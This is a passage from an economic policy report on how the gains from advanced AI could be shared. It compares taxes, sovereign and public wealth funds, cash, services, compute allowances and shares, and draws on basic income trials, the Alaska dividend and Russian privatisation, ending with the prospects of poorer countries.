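Growth helps more than either change if the minimum stays at $12,000 in today's prices. Once output had tripled, the payment would cost 3.7 per cent of output, and the present American rate would cover it when capital received 63 per cent of income. That is within the 60 to 70 per cent range that Economic Forces found plausible. So a fixed minimum might become affordable without changing how the public and the owners divide AI income, but one that keeps pace with output would require a larger share for the public.

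Nayebi found that competition between AI companies makes the payment harder to fund, because it lowers the profits that governments can tax. Monopoly can leave customers and governments dependent on a few suppliers, so Nayebi did not conclude that it is good. But a government that relied on AI profits to fund the payment would have a reason to tolerate the concentration of power that critics fear.

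Nayebi said explicitly that the equations do not establish whether anyone should share the gains or who should receive them. America's ability to tax an AI company does not give Americans the only claim to its profits, which may also depend on workers, data and minerals from other countries.

### What still works under full automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in three scenarios. In its model, physical capital includes computers and robots as well as buildings, and every machine needs instructions from either a person or AI software.

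If AI remains a tool, human thinking stays scarce and workers keep a stable share of income. The owners of AI software do very well for a while, but their share shrinks towards zero as software becomes plentiful. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, workers move into the tasks that still need them. Income ends up divided in much the same way, although inequality may stay high for longer.

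If AI can do every essential task, the supply of human labor no longer limits production. Software can run on whatever hardware is available, so computers and robots become the scarce resource, and their owners receive nearly all income. Income equality then depends on who owns the hardware and what governments do with the proceeds. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

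| Policy under full automation | Ownership of capital | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital (everyone receives a stake) | More equal | More equal |
| Tax on capital, computers or robots, paid out equally | Unchanged | More equal |
| Permits to build computers or robots, with the revenue paid out equally | Unchanged | More equal |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out equally | Unchanged | Somewhat more equal |
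| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Unchanged | Somewhat more equal |
| Tax on AI software or its tokens, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In *AI 2040*, the permits fund the citizen's dividend. Companies have to buy them before they build anything, which makes the charge harder to evade than a tax on profits. Growiec and colleagues favoured universal basic capital because it changes ownership directly and its value rises automatically with the capital stock. A basic income needs a rule that ties it to capital income, and owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Growiec and colleagues added that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

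The result for token taxes is the least secure. It depends on software becoming so plentiful that its owners earn almost nothing, but Growiec and colleagues left market power out of their model. A company with the only AI system good enough to run a hospital could charge a lot for it, and a tax on its sales could raise money while its lead lasted.

Growiec and colleagues ranked policies by how much they reduce inequality. Someone who puts inclusion first would rank them by how much money they raise, which can give a different order. Owners of land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Taxing away all of that income today would provide at most about $5,500 per American adult. If output grew tenfold and the resource share stayed the same, the tax would provide about $55,000 per adult, although the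 owners of machines would still be far richer than everyone else.

### Taxing capital that can move

A government can tax a data centre only if someone builds it where that government can reach it. Suppose investors want to earn 5 per cent after tax. If a country taxes returns at 40 per cent, a project there must earn 8.3 per cent before tax to attract them, while a project in a country with no tax needs to earn only 5 per cent. Projects that earn between 5 and 8.3 per cent before tax will go to the second country.

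Many companies now accept higher taxes because they need a country's skilled workers. If machines can do the same work anywhere, companies lose that reason to stay. They would not even have to move their equipment, since chips become obsolete within a few years and the replacements can be installed in another country. Profits are even easier to move, because a company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a tax haven, which then charges the rest of the company for using it.

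Growiec and colleagues expected companies to rely on such schemes unless countries cooperate. In 2021, governments agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, but that is less than half of the one-third share in Nayebi's calculation. Governments have a little leverage because data centres need land, electricity and permission to connect to the grid, so a country with plenty of cheap power can charge more before investors leave.

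Taxes also do less damage when they fall on rents, meaning returns above what investors needed to justify investing. Korinek and Lockwood recommended taxing rents heavily but conceded that rents are hard to identify. For example, suppose ten start-ups each spend $100 million, nine fail, and one ends up worth $1.1 billion. The winner's profit looks like a windfall, but investors who backed all ten made only 10 per cent. A tax that took half of that $1 billion profit and gave no refund for the failures would leave those investors with a 40 per cent loss, and they might not invest again.

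### Consumption, land and inheritance

Korinek and Lockwood thought consumption taxes should raise most of the money while machines displace workers but people still do most of the consuming. A steady consumption tax does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. It also reaches wealth that people have already built up. The location of the owner's machines matters less, because the government collects the tax where people spend.

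On its own, a consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people save less. An equal payment to everyone more than reverses this. With a 20 per cent tax, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods pays $4,000, and someone who buys $200,000 worth pays $40,000. If the government splits the $44,000 equally, each person receives $22,000, which leaves the first person $18,000 better off.

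A tax on spending raises little from very rich owners because they spend only a little of what they earn. At a rate of 20 per cent, an owner who makes $1 billion and spends $10 million would pay $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of their income, and nothing on what they reinvest. People can also avoid the tax by spending their money abroad, or by using a household robot to make things they would otherwise have bought.

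Korinek and Lockwood described a later stage in which AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI capital itself. They compared this to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more trees today leaves fewer for later. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. With that tax, AI capital that would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year would still grow by about 15 per cent. With other plausible assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate is 11 per cent.

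A tax on land avoids the problem of mobility, since nobody can move land abroad or make less of it in response. Korinek and Lockwood suggested that the same reasoning could apply to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare minerals and some unique datasets. But to tax land, officials have to separate the value of a site from that of whatever its owner has built there, and taxing the building by mistake discourages construction.

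An inheritance tax can stop fortunes from passing intact from one generation to the next, but it is a poor source of regular income. If each fortune changed hands every 30 years, a 40 per cent tax with no exemptions would raise about 1.3 per cent of private wealth a year. Actual inheritance taxes raise much less. *Inheritance Taxation in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2021) found that they supply about 0.5 per cent of tax revenue in the member countries that have them. The tax would also come too late for workers who lost their jobs to a company whose founders were 35, because it is collected only when the founders die. If AI greatly lengthened lives, the tax might rarely be collected at all.

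### Who controls the capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI classified proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the capital that produces their income. They set aside how much money governments would raise and how.

| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing; owners decide whether to give |
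| Universal basic income | Their votes, which influence taxes and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares, but only through the state |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and any votes attached |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own machines, which they can turn off |

Their survey also includes universal basic services, such as free housing and food. These limit what people can do with their share, which is a separate issue from who controls the capital. The kill switches are a deliberately extreme example. They would let a person whose labour had no value strike by turning off a machine, as workers can now strike by withholding their labour.

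When capital is mobile, a fund has one advantage over a tax. As a shareholder, the fund receives dividends wherever the company operates or moves, while a tax office may no longer be able to tax a company that leaves.

Trammell and Ho also asked why a state should hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy it. One reason is that some people would save too little or invest badly. Another is that widely spread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few owners, so each person's shares would also benefit their neighbours. A large fund may also be able to invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. None of these reasons makes the minimum more affordable, since a government still has to get the capital from someone.

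### A thousand dollars a year

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take capital directly, through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in shares. Roll Call (2026) reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

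The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 at current valuations. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million people.

A dividend of that size would help a poor family but is far from enough to live on. The official poverty guideline for an American living alone was $15,650 in 2025, about 15 times as much. The guideline for a family of four was $32,150, nearly eight times what four dividends would provide. The bill would also use the fund for education, health care and housing, which would either reduce the dividend or require additional money.

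To pay each person $15,650, the fund would have to be worth $107 trillion. If it still owned a half stake in the companies, they would have to be worth $214 trillion together, more than all the world's listed companies were worth in 2025. The payments would total $5.4 trillion a year, over a sixth of American output in 2025.

How long this would take depends on how much more the shares earn than the fund pays out. If they returned 7 per cent a year after inflation and the fund paid out 5, it would grow by about 2 per cent a year and need nearly 140 years. If they returned 25 per cent, it would need about 15 years. If AI halved the cost of living at the poverty line, the fund would have to grow less than eightfold, which would take about 11 years at the higher return. The fund could therefore provide a full minimum within a working lifetime only if AI companies grew extraordinarily fast or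 living became much cheaper. Until then, it could add to existing benefits but not replace a salary.

### Smaller and vaguer stakes

Sanders had no official cosponsors in June 2026, but President Trump had also proposed that the government take equity in AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), the White House had not disclosed how large the stake should be or how it would use the equity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The choice matters for inclusion, because a 50-year-old who had lost a job to AI would get nothing from an account for children.

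OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called for a public wealth fund, as Noema reported in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would include every citizen, even those with no money in financial markets. AI companies would help provide the initial capital, and the fund would invest in businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

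That wider range of investments could matter. If AI developers keep as little of the value they create as innovators did in Nordhaus's study, most of the gains will go to customers and other companies. The Sanders fund, which would own only AI businesses, could then miss much of the increase in wealth. If a few developers instead kept most of the profits, the Sanders fund would do better.

Anthropic has promised its fund a definite number of shares, but the fund would remain a company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic mentioned AI's effects on workers as one possible use of the fund and ruled out lobbying and political donations. With earlier pledges included, roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares would go to the public good, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in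 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

The fund's stake could grow if the company does. Suppose Anthropic's value rises from a baseline of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. If each 50 per cent increase builds on the last, there would be five increases, and the board could add 10 per cent of the company's shares to the fund's original 5 per cent. The stake would then be worth $1.5 trillion, and paying out 5 per cent of it each year would give each American about $220 a year. If each increase is instead 50 per cent of the baseline, there would be 18 increases, and the stake could reach 41 per cent. In either case, the board could decide to add nothing. The fund could not pay for a universal minimum, but it might support a much smaller group, such as people in one badly affected occupation.

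### Objections to public ownership

Some critics think taking half of a company is unjust to the people who built it. Sanders replies that companies built AI from "the collective knowledge of humanity" and the work of tens of millions of writers, artists and others. This argument weakens the owners' claim to all of the gains, but it does not explain why the share taken should be 50 per cent. It also gives people outside America whose work went into AI as good a claim as Americans have.

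A more practical objection is that the tax would discourage investment. Each company would pay it only once, but new companies would owe it when they passed the sales limit. Investors in a company worth $10 billion would lose $5 billion when its AI sales rose from $199 million to $201 million, so they might hold back its growth or start it in another country. The fund has an advantage over a tax because it would keep receiving dividends from a company that moved abroad, but that doesn't help with companies that start there.

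Norway, which supporters can cite, taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and still attracts drilling, but it also lets oil companies deduct their costs at the same rate, so the state shares their losses as well as their gains. The Sanders bill would take a half stake in successful companies without covering half the losses of those that fail. A smaller stake, or one the government paid for, would discourage fewer investors but also provide less money.

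The fund's value could also fall, and people who relied on the dividend would lose part of their income. If AI shares fell by half, the $1,023 dividend would become about $510. Sanders's office answered that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government, which is true in the sense that the government would not have bought the shares. OpenAI's more diversified fund would reduce the risk to recipients, as would paying out a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years.

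Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and could block decisions they thought would hurt Americans. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders sees this control as a main purpose of the bill, because fewer than a dozen company owners now make these decisions. The hardest objection to answer is that a president whose allies controlled the commission would have a great deal of influence over the country's most powerful technology.

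Norway's fund avoids some of this by investing only abroad and holding no more than a tenth of any company's voting shares. An American fund could hold shares without votes, but the existing owners would then still make the decisions.

Even a fund without shareholder voting rights would give the government and the public a financial interest in AI companies' profits. Suppose the fund had grown large enough to pay everyone $15,650 a year, and regulators wanted to halt a dangerous model. If the halt cut the value of AI companies by a fifth, each person could lose about $3,100 a year, and voters without wages might oppose the halt.

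## Forms of access: cash, services, computing power or shares

A government with the money for a universal minimum still has to decide what to give people. Mureithi (2026) noted in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that Elon Musk wants the government to pay everyone a "Universal High Income", while Altman has proposed that people own a share of what AI produces. Others favour free public services or a personal allowance of computing power.

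The choice between these forms partly decides how the gains are divided. Suppose a government spends a tenth of output on the minimum, and output then grows tenfold. A cash payment that only keeps up with prices would now take 1 per cent of output. Shares whose income keeps pace with output would still give people a tenth. Free health care could fall anywhere between the two, depending on whether it covers treatments invented after the service began.

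The form also affects which recipients benefit most. A health service helps sick people more than healthy ones, a computing allowance is most useful to people who know how to use it, and shares are most valuable to people who can afford to keep them.

### What a person receives

| Form | What a person can do with it | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Buy anything on sale | Losing wages | Prices rise, or the government cuts the payment |
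| Free basic services | Use the clinics, schools, homes or buses provided | High prices for essentials | Queues, poor quality and little choice |
| Computing allowance | Run AI systems, or rent out the allowance if the rules permit | Being unable to afford AI | The holder has no good use for it, or its price collapses |
| Individually held shares | Collect dividends, vote and perhaps sell | Falling behind as owners get richer | Share prices fall, or people sell too cheaply |

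Cash lets people decide what they need, but rising prices can reduce what it buys. If a family receives an extra $1,000 a month and the landlord raises the rent by $300, the family keeps $700. A family in free public housing would not face the rent increase, but it might have to live where the government had a flat available. Cash also does little for a sick person in a district with no doctor, at least until the new demand attracts one.

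A computing allowance that people may rent out is a kind of cash payment that rises and falls with the price of computing power. If they may not rent it out, it is worth only what they can do with it themselves. Altman does not say whether people could rent out his proposed "compute budget". Nor do Huang and Manning address renting in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, where they briefly suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen.

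The value of a computing allowance also depends on the unit in which it is set. A million input tokens a day for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $365 a year before the price cut of July 2026 and $73 a year afterwards. Someone who rented out the tokens to buy food would have lost four fifths of that income, while someone who used them would have lost nothing. A government could instead promise each person a fixed fraction of the country's computing power. The allowance would then grow with the total, but the government would have to make an allocation decision about how large the fraction should be.

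Shares held in a person's own name are harder to withdraw than a payment, because the government would have to take away property instead of changing a budget. They are less suitable as a minimum income, because dividends can fall, and someone without other income, such as wages or a pension, may have to sell when prices are low instead of waiting for the market to recover.

### The same resource in different hands

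In his lecture "Equality of What?" (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised theories of equality based only on what people have and not on what it does for them. He later used the example of a bicycle, which gives mobility to someone who can ride but not to someone whose disability prevents it. Bad roads, or a custom that women should not cycle, can have the same effect. Sen used "capability" to mean what a person is able to do or be, and argued that people differ widely in how well they can turn the same resources into capabilities.

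Cohen's man with painful arms needs more cash than his neighbours to be as well off as they are. People could differ even more in how much they benefit from the same amount of computing power, because using it well takes a device, a suitable language and good judgement.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half, chosen at random, could use WhatsApp to ask unlimited questions of an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each one with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received business training guides, which owners almost never use. The trial ran from May to November 2023. Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single measure of performance.

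The trial showed no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been in the top half beforehand did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those in the bottom half did worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the bottom half did nearly 10 per cent worse.

Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different parts of them. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, weaker owners tended to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, which often raised their costs or reduced their margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for instance, began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

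This early result comes from a model that is now far out of date. A better adviser might ask for the accounts before suggesting a price cut. The trial also left out the people who would probably find AI hardest to use. The median participant was 26 and had a college degree, and the researchers recruited everyone through Facebook advertisements. The gap might be wider among people who cannot read or have no phone.

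In two later studies, AI opened opportunities to more people, but those who already had skill or colleagues gained most. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups, some of which learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, with the largest gains among the most successful. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that more people launched products alone after ChatGPT appeared, but much of the growth came from short-lived, low-commitment projects, and teams kept their advantage in quality.

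In online retail experiments, by contrast, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found little statistical evidence that the gains differed between large and small sellers, and if anything small sellers gained more. The platform built AI into its own service, so sellers did not have to decide which advice to follow. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a tool that helped inexperienced workers imitate the best ones, but also a telemarketing trial in which AI screened out uninterested customers and left less skilled agents with harder calls.

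AI plausibly helps weaker users most when someone else has already adapted it to a particular job. If so, people who most need help might gain more from a clinic or school that uses AI well than from a personal allowance of computing power. The allowance would suit people who already have a business or project in mind.

Training might narrow the difference. David Holtz, who co-wrote the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there was some evidence for adding human coaches, and that the adviser cost only a few dollars per person. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI programme scored 67.6 per cent on a business plan, compared with 60.5 per cent for those who did not. But the study had only 52 students, and a good plan does not guarantee a profitable business. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative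 AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) is a registered trial in Tanzania of an adviser that people can talk to, which should help those who read poorly. It involves 1,200 business owners, according to Innovations for Poverty Action.

If AI becomes good enough to run the car wash, the owner's judgement will matter less. But every other car wash could use the same AI, and competition would pass much of the gain to customers. Owners with the most capital, or the most computing power beyond the basic allowance, might then be the ones who stay ahead.

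### What people did with cash

In a study by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month with no conditions from November 2020 to October 2023, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payments raised it by 40 per cent. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in transfers, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

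In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners also cut their hours, and for each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs and were no more likely to start a business.

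If cash payments led people to work less, as critics warn, the loss would matter less under full automation. Today, when someone works an hour less, output and tax revenue usually fall. If a machine could do the same job, society would lose very little from that hour of leisure.

The well-being results are more troubling for anyone who wants cash to replace a job. Recipients reported feeling better in the first year, but by the second they felt no better than the control group. The payments still let them buy more and have more free time. But the trial gives little reason to expect that $1,000 a month would make people happier in the long run, let alone make up for losing a career.

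In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly made much smaller payments to much poorer people, and the effects were larger. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, divided 295 villages at random into four groups:

| Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years |
| 71 | About $500 at the start |
| 100 | Nothing |

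After nearly two years, adults in the three paid groups had received about the same amount of money. In the villages with 12-year payments, businesses' revenues minus costs were about 50 per cent higher than in unpaid villages, and there were 25 per cent more non-farm businesses. People worked as much in total as before, but shifted from paid farm work to working for themselves. Lump sums helped businesses at least as much as the 12-year payments, while two-year payments helped noticeably less.

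Banerjee and colleagues attributed this to the cost of starting a business. Someone who wants to open a shop needs a large sum at once, which a lump sum provides. People expecting 12 years of payments have good reason to save for one, and many joined savings clubs to do so. With only two years of payments, the extra income may run out soon after the shop opens. Mental health improved in all three groups, but least with lump sums, perhaps because those households had put their money at risk and had no more coming. So the timing of a payment can change how people use it, even if the amount is the same.

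There is barely any evidence on people who have lost work to AI. In March 2026, a programme called the AI Dividend began paying some of them $1,000 a month for a year. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) reported that the programme would start with 25 to 50 people and $300,000, enough to pay 25 of them for the full year. BIEN also noted that the programme does not meet its definition of a basic income, which goes to everyone. The first year of payments is not over, and a group that small could reveal only very large effects.

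### Why a trial cannot show what a universal payment would do

A thousand trial recipients spread over 19 American counties are too few to change prices. A landlord in Dallas has no reason to raise rents because one tenant in several thousand has an extra $1,000 a month, but might do so if every tenant had it. Employers might also have to raise wages for unpleasant jobs if everyone could afford to refuse them, but no single recipient in a trial could make them do so.

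The Kenyan trial came closer, because GiveDirectly paid every adult in a village. In the long-term villages, the transfers were equal to about 15 per cent of what unpaid villages spent. Wages rose, and people put a higher value on the land they already owned. Across the three paid groups, land values rose by more than the total households had received. Some of the rise came from new buildings and other improvements, but some may have come because the villages had become more attractive places to live. Households there owned 1.7 acres on average, so many recipients shared in the increase, whereas in a city where most poor people rent, it would go to their landlords.

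Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In a separate Kenyan study, GiveDirectly gave 10,500 poor households a one-time payment of $1,000 each. Blair (2025) reported that the payments did not cause inflation. GiveDirectly reported that each dollar led to about $2.50 of local economic activity and that recipients were still spending about 12 per cent more up to seven years later.

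That money came from outside the villages. A country that funds a universal minimum through its own taxes takes money from some people to give to others, so it should not expect the same boost. Recipients in the trials also lived in an economy where other people had jobs. No experiment has tested what happens to ambition, marriage or politics when a whole society lives on payments funded by what machines produce.

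### Giving people assets in advance

Huang and Manning think a society that waits to share the gains until AI has displaced workers will probably be too late. They argue for predistribution, which means changing who has assets and opportunities before income is earned, instead of taxing and transferring it afterwards. By the time a large payment became necessary, the owners of AI might be powerful enough to avoid paying for it. Huang and Manning warn that there may be "no representation without taxation", because everyone else would have lost the leverage they get from working and paying taxes.

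They would therefore invest early in electricity, internet connections, AI tools and training, and give people a stake in companies. For example, a trucking company could hand over shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and some of those shares could go to the drivers it replaced. Their main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, housing and business loans. They credit it with helping to create the largest middle class in the country's history.

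The GI Bill also supports Sen's point. Black veterans had the same legal entitlement, but the loans came from banks, which mostly refused them. In a 1947 survey of 13 Mississippi cities, Black veterans had received two of more than 3,200 loans. An early right to an asset does not help people if someone else decides whether they can use it.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Huang and Manning contrast their approach with the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. They calculate that a company with profits equal to 10 per cent of world output would donate only about 1.81 per cent of those profits. This seems to be a mistake. In the proposal's example, companies give 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent,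 so the donation would be 1.81 per cent of world output, or 18 per cent of the profits. At today's level of output, that would be about $2 trillion a year, or roughly $240 for each person on Earth.

The correction makes the Windfall Clause ten times as generous as Huang and Manning thought, but they objected mainly to its timing, because by the time it applied, a company might be large enough to ignore its promise. Predistribution also has a timing problem, since it requires voters and companies to give something up before most of them have seen any harm. Huang and Manning themselves doubt that the political will for a large basic income will exist before labour markets collapse, though they note that a basic income paid early enough could count as predistribution too.

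Some of the assets Huang and Manning recommend would also lose their value under full automation. A course in using AI at work is a good investment only while employers need people with that skill. They reply that people could still own AI assets or use AI for their own purposes. That supports giving people shares and computing power, but it makes training much less important than their list of policies suggests.

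### Services, a dividend and a common fund

In July 2026, researchers at the Chinese think tank Pangoal proposed combining several forms of access. Their Yicai article, *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (roughly, "Distribution has become the key to where AI takes society"), compares the system to a building. The foundation is free or nearly free public services, starting with health care and education and later extending to housing, transport and access to information. The pillars are regular cash dividends for every citizen. The roof is a public wealth fund with stakes in AI companies, computing infrastructure and suppliers such as chipmakers.

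The fund's returns would pay for the dividend, so the cash would not depend on each year's taxes. Services would cover needs that people cannot safely leave to the market, and the dividend would give people a choice that services do not. The researchers also wanted extra help for the people AI hurts most, such as clerks, customer service staff and junior programmers. For the non-financial part of this help, they suggested honouring occupations that are disappearing, giving displaced workers a say in decisions, and investing in the public spaces of declining towns.

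They expected the arrangement to last because governments short of money tend to cut universal benefits first, and citizens who own an asset together are harder to take from than people who receive aid. A month later, in *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposed a permanent national fund with a similar aim. It would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private wealth.

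The three layers cover one another's weaknesses. If share prices fell, the dividend would shrink but the clinics would stay open, and a badly run clinic would matter less to someone with cash to go elsewhere. But the Pangoal researchers gave no amounts for the layers, which compete for the same money. A billion dollars spent on hospitals now cannot also go into the fund, where it would be worth $4.3 billion in 30 years at a real return of 5 per cent. Choosing how much to spend now divides the gains between people who are ill today and people who will live on the dividend later.

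### Claims that people can sell

Russia gave almost everyone a claim to its state-owned companies. From October 1992, each citizen could pay 25 roubles for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and about 144 million of 148 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it.

Russia's voucher privatisation was very successful at including people. But consumer prices rose about ninefold in 1993, and many families needed cash more than a small part of a factory that might close. Others put their vouchers in investment funds that failed or turned out to be frauds. In most companies, managers and workers could also buy a majority of the shares on easy terms. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who worked on the programme, estimated that all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion at voucher auction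 prices, or about $80 per citizen. By 2003, according to Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 business groups controlled around two fifths of sales in the industries they surveyed.

The freedom to sell vouchers was only one cause. In 1995, the government let a few bankers acquire large stakes in oil and metal companies through auctions that were widely seen as rigged. Those shares had never belonged to ordinary citizens, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this. Managers also issued new shares to their allies, which reduced small shareholders' stakes, so people who had kept their vouchers could still lose most of what they had.

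Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend but doesn't give them shares they could sell. The state has put part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal dividend. In 2019 the dividend was $1,606, according to Vivalt and colleagues. Someone who spends one year's dividend badly will receive another the next year, and a baby born into a poor family gets as much as one born into a rich family.

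The dividend also provides better evidence than a trial of the effects of a universal payment, because a whole state receives it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is too small to show whether people would keep working if they received enough to live on.

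Alaska's residents cannot sell their claims to the dividend, but politicians can still cut it. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which reduced it to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, the same as in 1982, though prices had more than tripled. It had been much higher in some of the years between. So Alaska included everyone and prevented private owners from buying up the claims, but it did not guarantee a worthwhile amount.

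Critics call a ban on selling paternalistic because it overrides people's own judgement about what they need, and some evidence supports them. Banerjee and colleagues report that when an earlier GiveDirectly programme let households choose, an overwhelming majority preferred a lump sum to smaller payments of the same total value, and lump sums worked well in the Kenyan trial.

Suppose someone has a permanent claim to $1,606 a year and owes $10,000 on a credit card at 25 per cent interest. If they sell the claim for $10,000 and pay off the debt, they lose $1,606 a year but save $2,500 in interest, so the sale makes sense for them. It is also a bargain for the buyer, since an investor who would accept a 5 per cent annual return would value the claim at about $32,000.

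The seller accepts so little because they cannot borrow cheaply. If the fund lent them $10,000 at 5 per cent and kept their dividends as repayment, they would clear the debt in about eight years and still own the claim. A ban on selling can trap a poor person in expensive debt while they hold an asset worth three times what they owe, but it does much less harm when people can get a fair loan.

Another reason for the ban is to protect people who don't sell. As Growiec and colleagues warned, sales would concentrate ownership again, and people who kept their claims would have to live with more powerful owners. Countries forbid people to sell their votes partly for this reason. The argument is strongest for shares that carry votes, but it also applies to the claims on space in *AI 2040*, which a buyer might keep for millions of years.

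Some sales could still be allowed. A person with a terminal illness might receive only one more payment from a claim worth $32,000, and could reasonably want the money now. The fund could buy the claim back at a fair price, which would help the seller without making any private owner more powerful. But if healthy people could do the same at 25, some would spend everything by 30, so they would still need a minimum in cash or services that they could not sell.

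## People in countries without leading AI companies

Alaska's dividend goes to Alaskans, and the Sanders fund would pay people in America. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, and about four fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. Their governments can tax what citizens spend on AI, but they cannot tax most of the profits. Norway can buy shares in the companies through its national fund, while Malawi has little money to do so. Including everyone therefore means either sending money or technology across borders or finding another way for poorer countries to keep getting richer.

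### How poorer countries caught up

For most of the twentieth century, rich countries tended to grow faster than poor ones. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that poorer countries have been catching up since the mid-1990s, though slowly. This is mainly because developing countries began to grow faster, not because rich ones slowed down.

The most successful developing countries put underused labour to work with imported equipment. If five adults farm a plot that needs only three, two can leave for a factory and the harvest barely shrinks. Imported sewing machines work as well in Dhaka as in Milan, but wages in Dhaka are far lower, so a factory there can undersell its foreign rivals. Its earnings pay for more machines, and its staff learn to make more complicated products. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) recount in *Artificial Intelligence,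 Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to specialise in growing rice. The Koreans replied that nobody ever became rich that way, and they industrialised instead.

Cheap labour gave investors a reason to put machines in poor countries, and that reason disappears if the machines need no workers. Suppose a worker with an imported machine makes shirts worth $8,000 a year after materials, and the machine costs $4,000 a year in interest and wear. The other $4,000 stays in the country as wages, taxes and local profit. If an automated line makes the same shirts for $7,500 a year, and a foreign lender financed it, only $500 stays. The owner might also prefer to install the line closer to the customers.

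Korinek and Stiglitz modelled the effect of automation on a country that earns its income by exporting the products of its labour. World output is *Y* = *K*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ, where *K* is capital (including people's skills), *L* is unskilled labour and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α. With three units of capital and one of labour, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 increases output by 12 per cent but cuts the total income of labour by 7 per cent. A country with no capital would therefore become 7 per cent poorer while the world became richer. If it imports its food, some of its people could go hungry.

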